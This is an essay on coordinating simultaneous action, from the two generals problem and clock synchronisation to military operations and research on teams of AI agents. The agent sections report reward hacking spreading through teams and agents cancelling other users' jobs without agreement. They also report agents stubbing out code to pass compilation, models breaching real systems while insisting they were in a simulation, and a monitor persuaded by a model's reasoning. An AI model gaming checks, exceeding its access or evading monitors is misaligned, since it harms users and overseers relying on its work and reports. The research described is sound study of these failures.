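The extra levels can make a practical difference, as a well-known puzzle shows. Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both therefore know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice thinks she may be clean, so she does not know whether Bob knows this. Their father then tells them both that at least one of them is muddy, and asks whether either can tell that they are muddy themselves. Both say no. Alice now reasons that if she were clean, Bob would have seen that and said yes, so she must be muddy. Bob reasons the same way. The father told them only what each already knew, but because he said it in front of both, each learned that the other knew it.

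Unlike the children, who needed just one more level of knowledge, the generals need every level. Halpern and Moses prove that under any rules that solve the generals' problem, the attack is common knowledge whenever it happens. They also prove that when messages can get lost, a fact can become common knowledge only if it would have done so with no messages arriving. Each message that gets through adds at most one level, and no finite number of levels is enough.

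Even reliable messages may not create common knowledge. Suppose every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and carries no timestamp. The sender has to wait a second to be sure that the message has arrived. The receiver cannot tell whether it was delayed, so he has to wait a second after receiving it to be sure that the sender knows he has it. Each further round of "I know that you know" adds another second, and the rounds never end. The problem is uncertainty about the delay. If every message took exactly one second, and everyone knew this, the sending of a message would become common knowledge after one second.

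Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, real systems can never acquire new common knowledge, because there is always some uncertainty about timing. The same is true of people talking in a room. People and computers still coordinate all the time, and Halpern and Moses explain this by arguing that most tasks don't need perfect simultaneity. Usually everyone only needs to act within a short interval, and weaker forms of common knowledge make that possible.

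The theorem is therefore a weaker obstacle to a simultaneous strike than it first appears. It rules out guaranteed coordination, but a coordinator may accept very good odds. Each general also refuses to move without being sure that the other will, whereas a pager explodes whether or not the others do. The problem matters most when one part acting alone would ruin the whole operation.

Halpern and Moses also count as common knowledge information that every processor has before it joins the system. Copies of one program could therefore start with the same plan, each knowing that the others had it. But the proof would still apply to anything they later had to agree on through unreliable messages.

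### Sending the message many times

The simplest way to get good odds is for General A to send several messengers and attack regardless, while B attacks if at least one arrives. If each messenger has an independent 30 per cent chance of getting lost, the chance of losing them all is 0.24 per cent with five messengers and about six in a million with ten.

The more instruments a coordinator has, the more times it must repeat an order to reach all of them. If each copy independently has a 30 per cent chance of being lost, sending five copies to each of 10,000 instruments will leave about 24 without the order. Sending ten copies to each gives a 94 per cent chance that every instrument receives at least one.

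Both calculations assume that messages get lost independently. If the enemy closes the valley, or a network fails, all the copies may disappear together. More messages also give the enemy more chances to intercept one, which matters if the attack depends on surprise.

### Agreeing on a time

The generals could have avoided the problem by choosing a time to attack before they separated, because the proof applies only if they start without a plan. Halpern and Moses point out that if everyone can see the same perfect clock, it becomes common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, without any messages. If people use separate clocks that differ slightly and each acts at five by their own clock, the gap between their actions will be no greater than the difference between the clocks.

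Computer clocks can now be synchronised very closely. *Firefly* (Dalal and Li, 2026) describes a Google system that keeps clocks within a data centre to less than 10 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) of one another. *Accurate Distributed Tracing for Large-Scale AI Infrastructure*, a technical paper from September 2026, reports a typical clock error of 91 nanoseconds and a worst case of 620 in a cluster of 2,048 machines built for AI work. With the ordinary method of setting clocks over a network, the typical error was 612 microseconds, which is thousands of times larger but still under a thousandth of a second.

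Keeping distant data centres synchronised is harder. *Spanner under the hood* (Judd, 2023) reports that the clocks on machines running Spanner, Google's worldwide database, are almost always accurate to within a millisecond. To allow for the remaining error, Spanner treats the current time as a range. It timestamps each change with the latest time in that range, then waits briefly until the earliest possible current time is past the timestamp before making the change visible.

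By comparison, *Tiga* (2025), a report on another database system, gives delays of 60 to 150 milliseconds for messages between distant regions. Machines on different continents can therefore start much closer together in time if they are told to act at noon than if they are told to act as soon as the order arrives. Either way, they would all start before any person could react, so very fine clock accuracy hardly matters for an attack on people.

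Shared clocks create a risk of common-cause failure, because a faulty time source could give the wrong time to every machine that relies on it. Tiga slowed down substantially in a test that deliberately made clock error nearly as large as the message delay. Two Google designs reduce this risk. Firefly has each machine compare its clock with several randomly chosen others, so that no single clock is essential. Spanner's time servers use either satellite signals or atomic clocks, which tend to fail for different reasons.

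An accurate clock also doesn't help if people disagree about what the time means, as happened when the Communists had two starting dates in 1968. Computers have a small version of this problem with leap seconds, which timekeepers occasionally add to keep clocks in step with the Earth's rotation. AWS's *Precision clock and time synchronization on your EC2 instance*, a guide from Amazon's cloud computing business, says that some of its time services add the extra second gradually, while its most precise clock adds it all at once. The services show different times during the adjustment, so Amazon advises customers not to mix them.

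### Changing the time

Changing an agreed time requires a new message, as Hanoi found in 1968. The generals then face their original problem again, and it may be worse, because a change that reaches only some units splits an operation that would otherwise at least have started together.

Suppose 100 units are due to attack and a coordinator wants to postpone, but each unit has an independent 95 per cent chance of receiving the message. On average, five units will attack at the old time, and the chance that all 100 receive the message is about 0.6 per cent. When a convoy apparently missed the postponement of D-Day, aircraft and destroyers had time to turn it back, but there would be far less time to stop software acting on a timer.

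The coordinator can choose which mistake to risk. If units are to attack unless told otherwise, one that misses the cancellation will attack when it should not, whereas if they must wait for a final confirmation, one that misses it will stay behind. Repeating the message makes either mistake less likely, but the generals' proof shows that no exchange of messages can rule out both.

Machines with a working connection can do better by receiving the order late, with a start time included. Five seconds' notice is plenty for several copies of the order to arrive, and the machines can still start together by their clocks. With five seconds' notice instead of Hanoi's 72 hours, a coordinator can cancel until almost the last moment by not sending the order.

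This only works if the instruments can receive messages up to the end. A coordinator that needs to hide them may have to keep them disconnected or limit how often they check for orders, because their traffic could give them away. It then has to choose the time further in advance, and some of them may not hear about a later change.

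## Teams of AI agents, 2025 and 2026

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal. It is less predictable than one of CrowdStrike's sensors because it has to interpret its orders. Each agent in a team usually has its own context, which is the text it can currently see: its instructions, the messages it has received and a record of what it has done. Even copies of the same model can't read each other's contexts, so they have to send messages or leave files where others will look. Information is therefore dispersed among them, much as Watts says it is in an army, although agents don't get tired or frightened.

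Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) suggests that agents could eventually deal with each other more often than people deal with each other or with agents. In most experiments so far, a team of agents did worse than a single agent given the whole job. But teams have finished software projects much faster than people could have.

### When nobody owns the whole result

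In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents had to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient.

The agents could not meet both goals. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis. Treating 27 of them and nobody else would cost $1,445 a patient on average, but keeping to the budget meant treating 14 patients at most. The researchers compared which goal single agents and teams chose to give up.

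Each team had a manager and eight coders, all copies of one model. The manager divided the program into eight parts, one for each coder, and the coders could not message each other. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and 5 points or less for the other two models.

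In a second task, the agents wrote a program to recommend popular news articles without spreading misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, compared with 12 to 17 for the other models. A developer therefore can't assume that a model whose teams behave well on one job will also behave well on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to somebody else. Another AI model read the records of every run and noted whether any agent had tested the finished program, noticed that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. Mythos Preview's teams did all three less often than its single agents. Across the five models, single agents' programs caught 24 percentage points more of the cases than teams' programs did. Adjusting for the three behaviours reduced the difference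 to 4 points.

In that analysis, the model taking the notes had access to the outcome of each run, which may have influenced its notes, though it had to support each one with a quotation. On the news task, the three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

The tests of remedies provide stronger evidence, because the researchers changed one thing at a time. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the sepsis gap. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change anyone's work, worked on three of the five models. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a safety specification that the manager wrote before dividing up the work. Having agents review each other's code did not reliably help, even with instructions to consider the safety of the whole system.

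At Desert One in 1980, too, several officers each had part of the job, and some pilots did not know who was in command. But the agents may have held back for a different reason. Developers train them to follow instructions closely, so an agent told to write one part of a program may leave the rest alone. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that this is often sensible, since an agent that goes beyond its instructions can also do harm.

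### Cheating that spreads

Agents that do look at each other's work can learn the wrong things from it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade agents to get round the tests and told them to stop and explain if they could not finish.

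Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of the code their teammates had submitted. An automatic system marked code in the record as accepted if it passed the tests. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent when the record contained only honest work.

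Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

Agents may have copied accepted cheats because they took acceptance as permission, or simply because the cheats showed them a method that worked. Both probably matter. Agents copied the same cheat far more often when the record marked it as accepted, which suggests that permission matters, but many copied it even when it was rejected, which gave them no permission. Permission could also lead agents to cheat without an example to copy. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated, compared with 4 of 68 agents who had an empty record and instructions without that sentence.

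To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that were always honest. After three rounds, 30 per cent of the remaining agents cheated in networks where the honest agents stayed silent, compared with 12 per cent where the honest agents posted warnings that the test was faulty. Across the networks, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of those without one.

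Warnings worked best before anyone had approved the cheat. In one experiment, a single unmarked cheat led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning reduced that to 12, and two warnings to 2. Once a cheat was marked as accepted in the record, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

The habit of cheating faded when agents lost their context. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figure fell to 39 per cent. In the large networks, no agent cheated on the second problem. Restarting an agent is an easy remedy, and armies have no equivalent for their soldiers.

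Only Claude Opus 5.5 resisted completely, reporting the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking of models may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

If cheating had spread through a team, a coordinator that relied on test results would see good results from almost every agent. North Vietnam's leaders had a similar problem before the Tet Offensive, when junior officials sent their superiors reports that fit the official doctrine.

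### One agent for each user

In those experiments, all the agents in a team had the same task. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) gave each agent a different user to serve and made the users share something scarce. This differs from the usual principal-agent problem because the group can suffer even when each agent serves its own user faithfully. The study ran 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, with up to five models, and compared teams with a single agent, the coordinator, that served all the users.

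| What the users shared | Model | One coordinator | Team that could send messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computing budget | Claude Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| A queue for getting code into a release | Claude Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's calendar | Claude Opus 5 | 84% | 71% |
| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 74% | 65% |

The figures for the computing budget and the release queue are shares of the best achievable result. For the clinic, the figure is how often the team booked an urgent patient in time and found a new appointment for the patient who lost the slot. In the fourth setting, agents arranged shared meals, bookings and trips, and one user made a special request. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the teams did.

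Larger teams often had a higher proportion of idle agents. As the teams sharing a computing budget grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that ever did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5 and from 82 to 25 per cent for one OpenAI model.

In the shared bookings, messages nearly always got through, unlike those in the two generals problem, but many arrived too late to affect the order. In at least 94 per cent of completed team bookings, someone had sent the special request to the agent that placed the order. But the request was in that agent's context when it placed the order in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The researchers then reran failed bookings with software that stopped an agent from ordering until it had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent in reruns without the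 software.

More communication did not always help. In the clinic, Opus 5 teams did better without direct messages because they could still share notes and a calendar. They booked 81 per cent of patients successfully, compared with 70 per cent in matched runs with direct messages. Many failures were not due to missing information. In scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, at least one agent had all the facts by the end in 80 per cent of the cases that Opus 5 teams failed. The agents often booked these patients for a later day instead of moving a routine appointment. When every agent was given firmer booking rules, the Opus 5 teams' success rate rose from 71 to 95 per cent, higher than the coordinator's.

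Paliskara and colleagues chose requests that one model could handle easily, so their results don't show how a single coordinator would manage a job too big for one context window. An AI directing its own copies could also give them all the same goal. That would remove the conflicts between users, but it wouldn't stop agents from sitting idle or reading messages too late.

### Sixteen agents and one bug

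Copies of one model can also interfere with each other because they tend to make the same choice when they have the same information, even if the job requires them to choose differently.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) gives a small example. Nine agents each had to send a job to service A or service B without seeing what the others chose. A could complete six jobs and B could complete two, so the agents could complete eight if they split up properly. They all had the same prompt, which included a report that A was working again. Choosing A was reasonable for each agent, but when all nine did so, they completed only six jobs and left B idle. If each had chosen at random, with an 81 per cent probability of picking A, they would have completed about 7.3 jobs on average.

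The same thing happened in a much larger project in early 2026. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Anthropic researcher Carlini describes giving 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the job of writing a compiler, a program that translates code written by people into instructions a computer can run. Carlini wanted it to be able to compile the Linux kernel.

The team had no manager. An agent claimed a task by writing a text file with the task's name, and if two agents claimed the same one, the system made the second choose another. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code and then merged its changes with the other agents'. At first this worked well, because the compiler was failing hundreds of separate tests and each agent could pick a different one.

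Then the agents reached the Linux kernel, which was effectively one enormous test. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes, so sixteen agents were no more useful than one. They still had their system for claiming tasks, but it could not divide a job that looked to all of them like a single task.

Carlini solved this with GCC, an established, working compiler. A new test program used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the agents' compiler to compile the rest. If the resulting kernel ran, the bug was not in the files the agents' compiler had handled. If it failed, an agent could narrow down the cause by compiling some of those files with GCC instead. Each agent now had a different set of files and could find a different bug. If 30 bugs remained and each of 16 agents landed on one at random, they would be working on about 13 different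 bugs on average, instead of one.

Carlini says that Claude can't tell how long things take and will spend hours running tests, so the test program had a fast option that ran only a small sample of them. Each agent ran the same sample every time, which made new faults easy to notice. The samples differed between agents, so together they covered all the tests.

After two weeks and just under $20,000 in computing costs, the team had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working Linux kernel. But on ordinary PCs it relied on GCC for one small part of the process, the code it produced ran slowly, and towards the end of the project new features often broke old ones. Willison, in *The Claude C Compiler*, quotes a review by the compiler expert Chris Lattner, who compared the compiler to the work of a strong undergraduate team.

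### Sixty-four agents and the Bun rewrite

Three months later, up to 64 agents at a time rewrote Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move about 535,000 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Sumner reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that the rewrite took 11 days in May 2026 and about $165,000 of computing at list prices. He thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

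This project also began with agents undoing each other's work. About two minutes into the first full run, one agent temporarily set aside changes in the shared files, another brought them back, and then an agent discarded uncommitted changes. Sumner could not give every agent its own copy of the code because the copies would have filled the disk. He banned the commands that affected other agents' files and divided the agents among four copies. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, fixing the problems with the run took about a day.

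Sumner had tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At one stage the 64 agents worked in 16 groups of four. In each group, one agent fixed the code, two tried to find reasons it was wrong, and the fourth applied their corrections. The reviewers saw only the changes, not the first agent's reasoning. When the new code produced about 16,000 errors, a program sorted them by file so that the agents could divide them up.

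The agents also misread an order in a way that made it easier to carry out. Sumner told them to get every part of the program to compile, and they replaced functions that caused errors with empty placeholders. They added long comments to justify their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within a few hours.

Shared equipment also caused trouble. One slow search could freeze the disk for minutes, and the machine crashed several times during testing. But by the end, the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests, which include more than a million individual checks. Sumner later counted 19 bugs that the rewrite had introduced, all since fixed, and 128 old bugs that it had removed.

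Review worked much better here than in the sepsis experiment, probably because Sumner's reviewers could compare each new file with an original that already worked. The tests also checked the whole program, so they could catch faults that fell between two agents' tasks. The sepsis teams had to decide for themselves whether anyone should test the finished program.

The job also divided easily into files, unlike compiling the Linux kernel, and the agents were more capable than Carlini's. Sumner supervised them for most of the 11 days, reading their output and changing their instructions when something went wrong.

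### Mistaking the real world for a test

Agents can also share a mistaken belief about where they are. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Each run involved only one agent.

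In July, Anthropic described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. It withdrew that explanation after further study and now thinks the models' reasoning was biased towards the conclusion that let them carry on.

The clearest example is Claude Mythos 5, which repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it was not. Researchers replayed parts of the run with more signs that the surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions barely changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real and concluded that it was in a complete replica of it. It eventually realised its mistake and stopped, but when researchers reran the episode,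 it usually did not stop.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

When researchers showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual pieces of the evidence without the rest of the run, those copies were much more likely to recognise a real system. But one of Anthropic's newer monitors, an AI that looks for dangerous behaviour in a model's written reasoning, would have missed the incident because that reasoning persuaded it too. This suggests that Sumner was right not to show his reviewers the first agent's reasoning, since a copy may be less likely to catch another copy's mistake after reading the argument for it.

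An AI could also mistake a real situation for a test simply because tests are common. Suppose it encounters 1,000 realistic tests for every real situation of the same kind, and then notices something 100 times as likely to appear in a real situation as in a test. The chance that its situation is real is still only about 9 per cent. Consulting its copies would not help if they had all seen the same evidence.

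### How the research began in 2025

Cemri, Pan and colleagues made the first systematic catalogue of failures in agent teams in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025). They identified 14 kinds of failure from 150 records of teams at work, then applied the list to a larger collection. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that about 42 per cent of these failures came from how people had specified the system and its roles, 37 per cent from misunderstandings and conflicts between agents, and 21 per cent from poor checking of the results.

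The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3, were much weaker than today's, but the researchers predicted that better models would not be enough. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) quotes their argument that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically" if their structure is flawed.

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, task and structure, keeping the total computing budget equal. On financial analysis, which divides neatly into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent. Every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent on planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before.

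They attribute this partly to communication. A single agent has access to everything it has done, while members of a team have to condense their information into messages, which use up part of the same budget. Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent once the single agent could already complete more than about 45 per cent of a task. Errors multiplied about 17-fold when agents worked separately with no check on their output, but only about four-fold when a central agent checked it.

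Kim and colleagues turned these patterns into a formula that picked the best structure for 87 per cent of new cases. But it explained only a little over a third of the variation in performance, so it is better at choosing between structures than at predicting how well one will work. The equal budgets also matter when comparing this study with the Bun rewrite, because Sumner was willing to pay for thousands of extra messages and reviews to finish in days.

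Later studies have mostly refined this picture. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) finds that teams building web applications used the least computing per agent with about eight agents, and that coordination took increasingly more computing in larger teams. Bun's use of 64 agents is consistent with this finding, because they mostly worked in small groups that interacted little with each other.

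*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) finds that agents in teams that failed at puzzles often stated or assumed facts without confirming them with their partners. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) revises the 2025 catalogue for agents that keep separate contexts and serve different people. Some old failures disappear, such as a team losing its shared conversation history, but new ones arise, such as agents never discovering that one of them has a useful ability.

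### What better models have changed

The clearest improvement is in what the agents can do. Carlini gave the compiler project to successive Claude models. Early Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large sets of tests but could not compile any large real program. Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux.

Some bad behaviour has also become rarer, at least in some models. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that they were in a simulation, and this time they were right, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real incident. When agents shared a computing budget, Sonnet 5 agents sometimes cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without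 agreement, while the more capable Opus 5 never did. But OpenAI's models and the Chinese model Qwen3.8-max did this about four to seven times per run, so the behaviour seems to depend on the developer as well as on ability.

Coordination has improved less. On the shared computing budget, a Sonnet 5 team achieved 38 per cent of what its coordinator achieved alone, and an Opus 5 team achieved 47 per cent. The absolute gap still widened, from 20 to 34 points, because the stronger model gained even more when it worked alone. In the sepsis experiment, the most capable model had by far the largest gap. Agents overwrote each other's work in the compiler project in February, and a stronger model's agents did the same in May.

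The 2025 prediction has therefore held up fairly well. Organising the agents better often fixed problems that remained after the models improved, sometimes within hours. But people usually had to see the agents fail before they knew what to change. Carlini designed the test program that separated the 16 agents, and Sumner spotted the empty placeholders.

Some of the fixes also worked less well in bigger teams. When Paliskara and colleagues added a lead agent with instructions to put the most valuable jobs first, Claude teams serving four or eight users did better than a single coordinator. Teams serving 16 users improved too, but still did worse than a single coordinator.

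## What separated success from failure

Eight operations, from D-Day to the Caracas raid, had both a plan and an opponent, so they are roughly comparable. The results below are for the operations themselves, not the wars or politics that followed.

| Operation | Parts that had to work | Rehearsal | Secrecy | Slack | Opponent's readiness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Day, 1944 | The crossing, then enough of many landings | By individual units | Fleet crossed undetected | Later waves, freedom to improvise | Defences manned, but no invasion expected that day | Foothold gained, many first-day aims missed |
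| Israeli air strike, 1967 | About 11 separate airfield attacks | Thorough, over years | Radio silence, late briefing | Repeat attacks, but few fighters left at home | Warned but not alert | Most of Egypt's air force destroyed |
| Tet Offensive, 1968 | Dozens of attacks, then an uprising | None known for the whole plan | Strict, and it hid a clash of dates | Many troops, but no way to correct the date | Partly alerted a day early | Defeated, with no uprising |
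| Tehran rescue, 1980 | Six of eight helicopters, then every later stage | Only in separate parts | Strict even inside the force | Two spare helicopters | Unaware | Abandoned before reaching Tehran |
| 11 September 2001 | Four separate hijackings | Flight training | Careless at the top | Movable date, little on the day | Government unprepared, passengers on one flight warned | Three of four aircraft hit their targets |
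| Pagers, 2024 | One signal and enough of about 5,000 devices | Repeated tests of the device | Extreme, but close to breaking | Duds tolerable, movable date | Suspicious | Thousands injured, civilians among them |
| Ukrainian drone raid, 2025 | Trucks near several bases, and live links | Not reported | Drivers apparently unaware | Several bases, pilots could change targets | Unaware | About 10 to 15 aircraft destroyed, by outside counts |
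| Caracas raid, 2026 | A few helicopters and one assault | On a replica | Timing hidden, build-up visible | Choice of night, rescue teams | Expecting an attack at some point | Maduro captured |

The number of steps that must succeed in sequence matters more than the number of parts, which predicts very little. Thousands of pagers exploded largely as planned, while the Tehran rescue, with eight helicopters, failed at its first stop. The rescuers had to reach the desert strip, refuel, hide for a day, storm the embassy and fly everyone out. If each of those five stages had an 85 per cent chance of working, the whole plan had only about a 44 per cent chance.

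### Rehearsal, simplicity and McRaven's theory

*Spec Ops*, which grew out of William McRaven's 1993 thesis, makes the best-known case for simple, well-rehearsed plans. McRaven was a US Navy SEAL officer who later commanded the raid that killed Osama bin Laden. He wanted to know why small forces sometimes win, given Clausewitz's view that defence is the stronger form of war and that attackers need superior numbers to overcome it.

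McRaven's answer is relative superiority, which an attacking force, usually the smaller one, has when it holds a decisive advantage over a larger or well-defended enemy. In 1940, 69 German commandos attacked the Belgian fort of Eben Emael, which had a garrison of 650. McRaven thinks they gained relative superiority within five minutes, although the Belgians fought on for another day. Attackers then have to keep it. In 1943, Otto Skorzeny's men reached the Italian dictator Benito Mussolini four minutes after landing on the mountain where he was imprisoned, but they still had to get him down and back to Rome.

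*Why Special Operations?* (Schroden 2020) explains how McRaven graphs a mission's probability of success over time. The line jumps when the attackers gain relative superiority, and McRaven calls the space above the line the area of vulnerability. The longer the attackers take to gain relative superiority, the more likely friction is to ruin the mission.

His six principles for keeping that area small are simplicity, security, repetition, surprise, speed and purpose. He says the force should make a simple plan, hide it, rehearse it realistically many times, and then attack quickly and unexpectedly with a clear aim. According to The Objective Standard, he ties simplicity to limited objectives, so his theory overlaps with the argument about objectives below.

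The Caracas raid fits McRaven's six principles well, with one compound, a replica to practise on and a few hours of exposure. The Israeli air strike fits too, though it was much larger than the raids he had in mind. Eagle Claw, the failed Tehran rescue, also supports the principles, since its plan was long and the force never rehearsed it together. But secrecy was the main obstacle to rehearsal, which shows that the principles can conflict. McRaven recognises that they are hard to balance, but planners can't learn from his list how much security to give up for more repetition.

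D-Day succeeded although it was neither simple nor quick, but it is not really a counterexample to McRaven's theory, which covers short raids. Small Wars Journal's *Book Review* (2025) quotes his view that operations to hold ground are a poor use of special forces.

His method is a bigger problem. He studied eight operations:

- the German attack on Eben Emael in 1940
- the Italian torpedo attack on British ships at Alexandria in 1941
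- the British raid on the dry dock at Saint-Nazaire in 1942
- the rescue of Mussolini in 1943
- the British midget-submarine attack on the battleship *Tirpitz* in 1943
- the American raid on the Cabanatuan prison camp in the Philippines in 1945
- the American raid on the Son Tay prison camp in North Vietnam in 1970
- the Israeli rescue of hostages at Entebbe in Uganda in 1976

Sandboxx's *Spec Ops*, an article about McRaven's book, says that his six principles "dominated every successful mission" in it. Without a similar set of failures, nobody can tell whether failed raids followed the principles just as closely. Schroden jokes that theories of special operations tend to come with cases "hand-picked to illustrate the utility and superiority of the new theory". McRaven says that all eight missions had virtually unlimited resources and national-level intelligence, so ample support may explain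 some of what he credits to good planning.

It can also be hard to tell when a force has gained relative superiority until the result is known. At Saint-Nazaire the British rammed the dock with an old destroyer full of explosives. McRaven thinks they gained relative superiority when the ship reached the outer harbour, two miles from the dock and before any fighting.

### Slack, local discretion and Perrow's accidents

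D-Day is the best evidence for slack. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, where more than half the reactor core melted, the sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory of why slack matters. His encyclopedia article *Accidents, Normal* explains that two properties make a system prone to unforeseen accidents.

One is complexity, by which he means that parts can affect each other in unexpected ways. A fault in the middle of an assembly line does not interact strangely with a fault near the end, but similar faults might interact that way in a chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to run another. The other property is tight coupling, which means that steps have to follow in a fixed order without delay and with little slack. A dam is tightly coupled but not complex, so when it breaks the cause is usually easy to understand, even if nobody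 can stop the water. A university is complex but loosely coupled, because it can find a substitute for an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

When a system has both properties, small failures can combine and spread before anyone understands them. Three Mile Island had four failures, three of which had happened before. The operators could easily have dealt with any one of the four alone. Together, the failures produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Perrow calls such accidents "normal" because they are inescapable in such a system, even if they are rare.

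The four hijackings on 11 September did not depend on one another, but they interacted unexpectedly when passengers on the delayed fourth flight heard about the first crashes and fought back as a result. Several small faults combined to cause the CrowdStrike outage, as in the accidents Perrow describes, but a routine check would have prevented it. Perrow excludes avoidable mistakes, so he does not count Challenger, Bhopal, Chernobyl or Exxon Valdez as true system accidents.

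Precise timing alone did little harm in 1967 or in the pager attack. Perrow's theory allows for this, because the parts of those operations hardly interacted. Caracas fits the theory less well, because more than 150 aircraft had to work together on a tight schedule, and they did. But Perrow says system accidents are rare, so a single success can't refute him. This makes the theory hard to test on operations that happen only once.

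Perrow also argues that a complex, tightly coupled system needs both central and local control, and he doubts that an organisation can have both. Tight coupling requires central control, because only people at the top can see the whole system and there is no time for debate, while complexity requires local control, because only the people on the spot can make sense of an unexpected combination of faults.

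Local judgement helped off Omaha, where the officers who refused to launch their tanks could see the waves. The pilot who turned back over Iran also used his own judgement, but he did not know that clear air lay ahead. Local judgement seems to help mainly when the person using it has the relevant information.

Perrow later became somewhat more optimistic about large systems. When the year 2000 arrived, the date faults left in the world's computers caused only isolated failures. He suggested that societies may work less like a power grid than like a web, in which people find routes that no engineer planned. The Americans got off Omaha beach in much this way, by finding routes that were not in the plan.

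Slack can't prevent every failure, though. The Tet attackers had far more people than they needed for any one town, and a second stage in reserve, but spare troops could not replace an uprising that never came. Spares can also do harm, as the political scientist Scott Sagan argued in work that Perrow cites. Two more helicopters might have saved Eagle Claw, but the crews would have had to park and refuel them in the dark at a site where a collision killed eight men.

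### The opponent's own friction

In most of the successful cases, something went badly wrong for the other side. Egypt never received the radar warning from Jordan, German commanders in Normandy could not tell for hours whether an invasion had begun, and American air defence chased an aircraft that had already crashed. These are cases of relative friction, which Watts thinks matters most in combat.

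An operation can still fail against an unready opponent, however. The Iranians did not know Eagle Claw was happening, and it failed anyway. The Venezuelans seem to have expected some kind of attack and still lost, partly because the Americans caused much of the friction they faced.

How long attackers can withstand their own problems depends mostly on the problems their opponent is having. The 9/11 hijackers had enough time to hit their targets with three aircraft but not with the fourth. At Omaha, the Germans' problems gave the Americans most of a morning to recover from theirs. The Tet attackers needed to hold the cities long enough for a revolution, but the defenders recovered much sooner. It is much harder for a planner to estimate how long the enemy will stay confused than how long an operation will take.

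### How much the objective demanded

This explanation fits the table best. The operations that came closest to their plans had narrow aims and targets the attackers knew well. The Israelis attacked runways, which are fixed targets. The Americans in Caracas were after one man and had a source who followed his movements. In Lebanon, Hezbollah handed the devices to the people Israel wanted to target, although Israel did not know who was holding each one.

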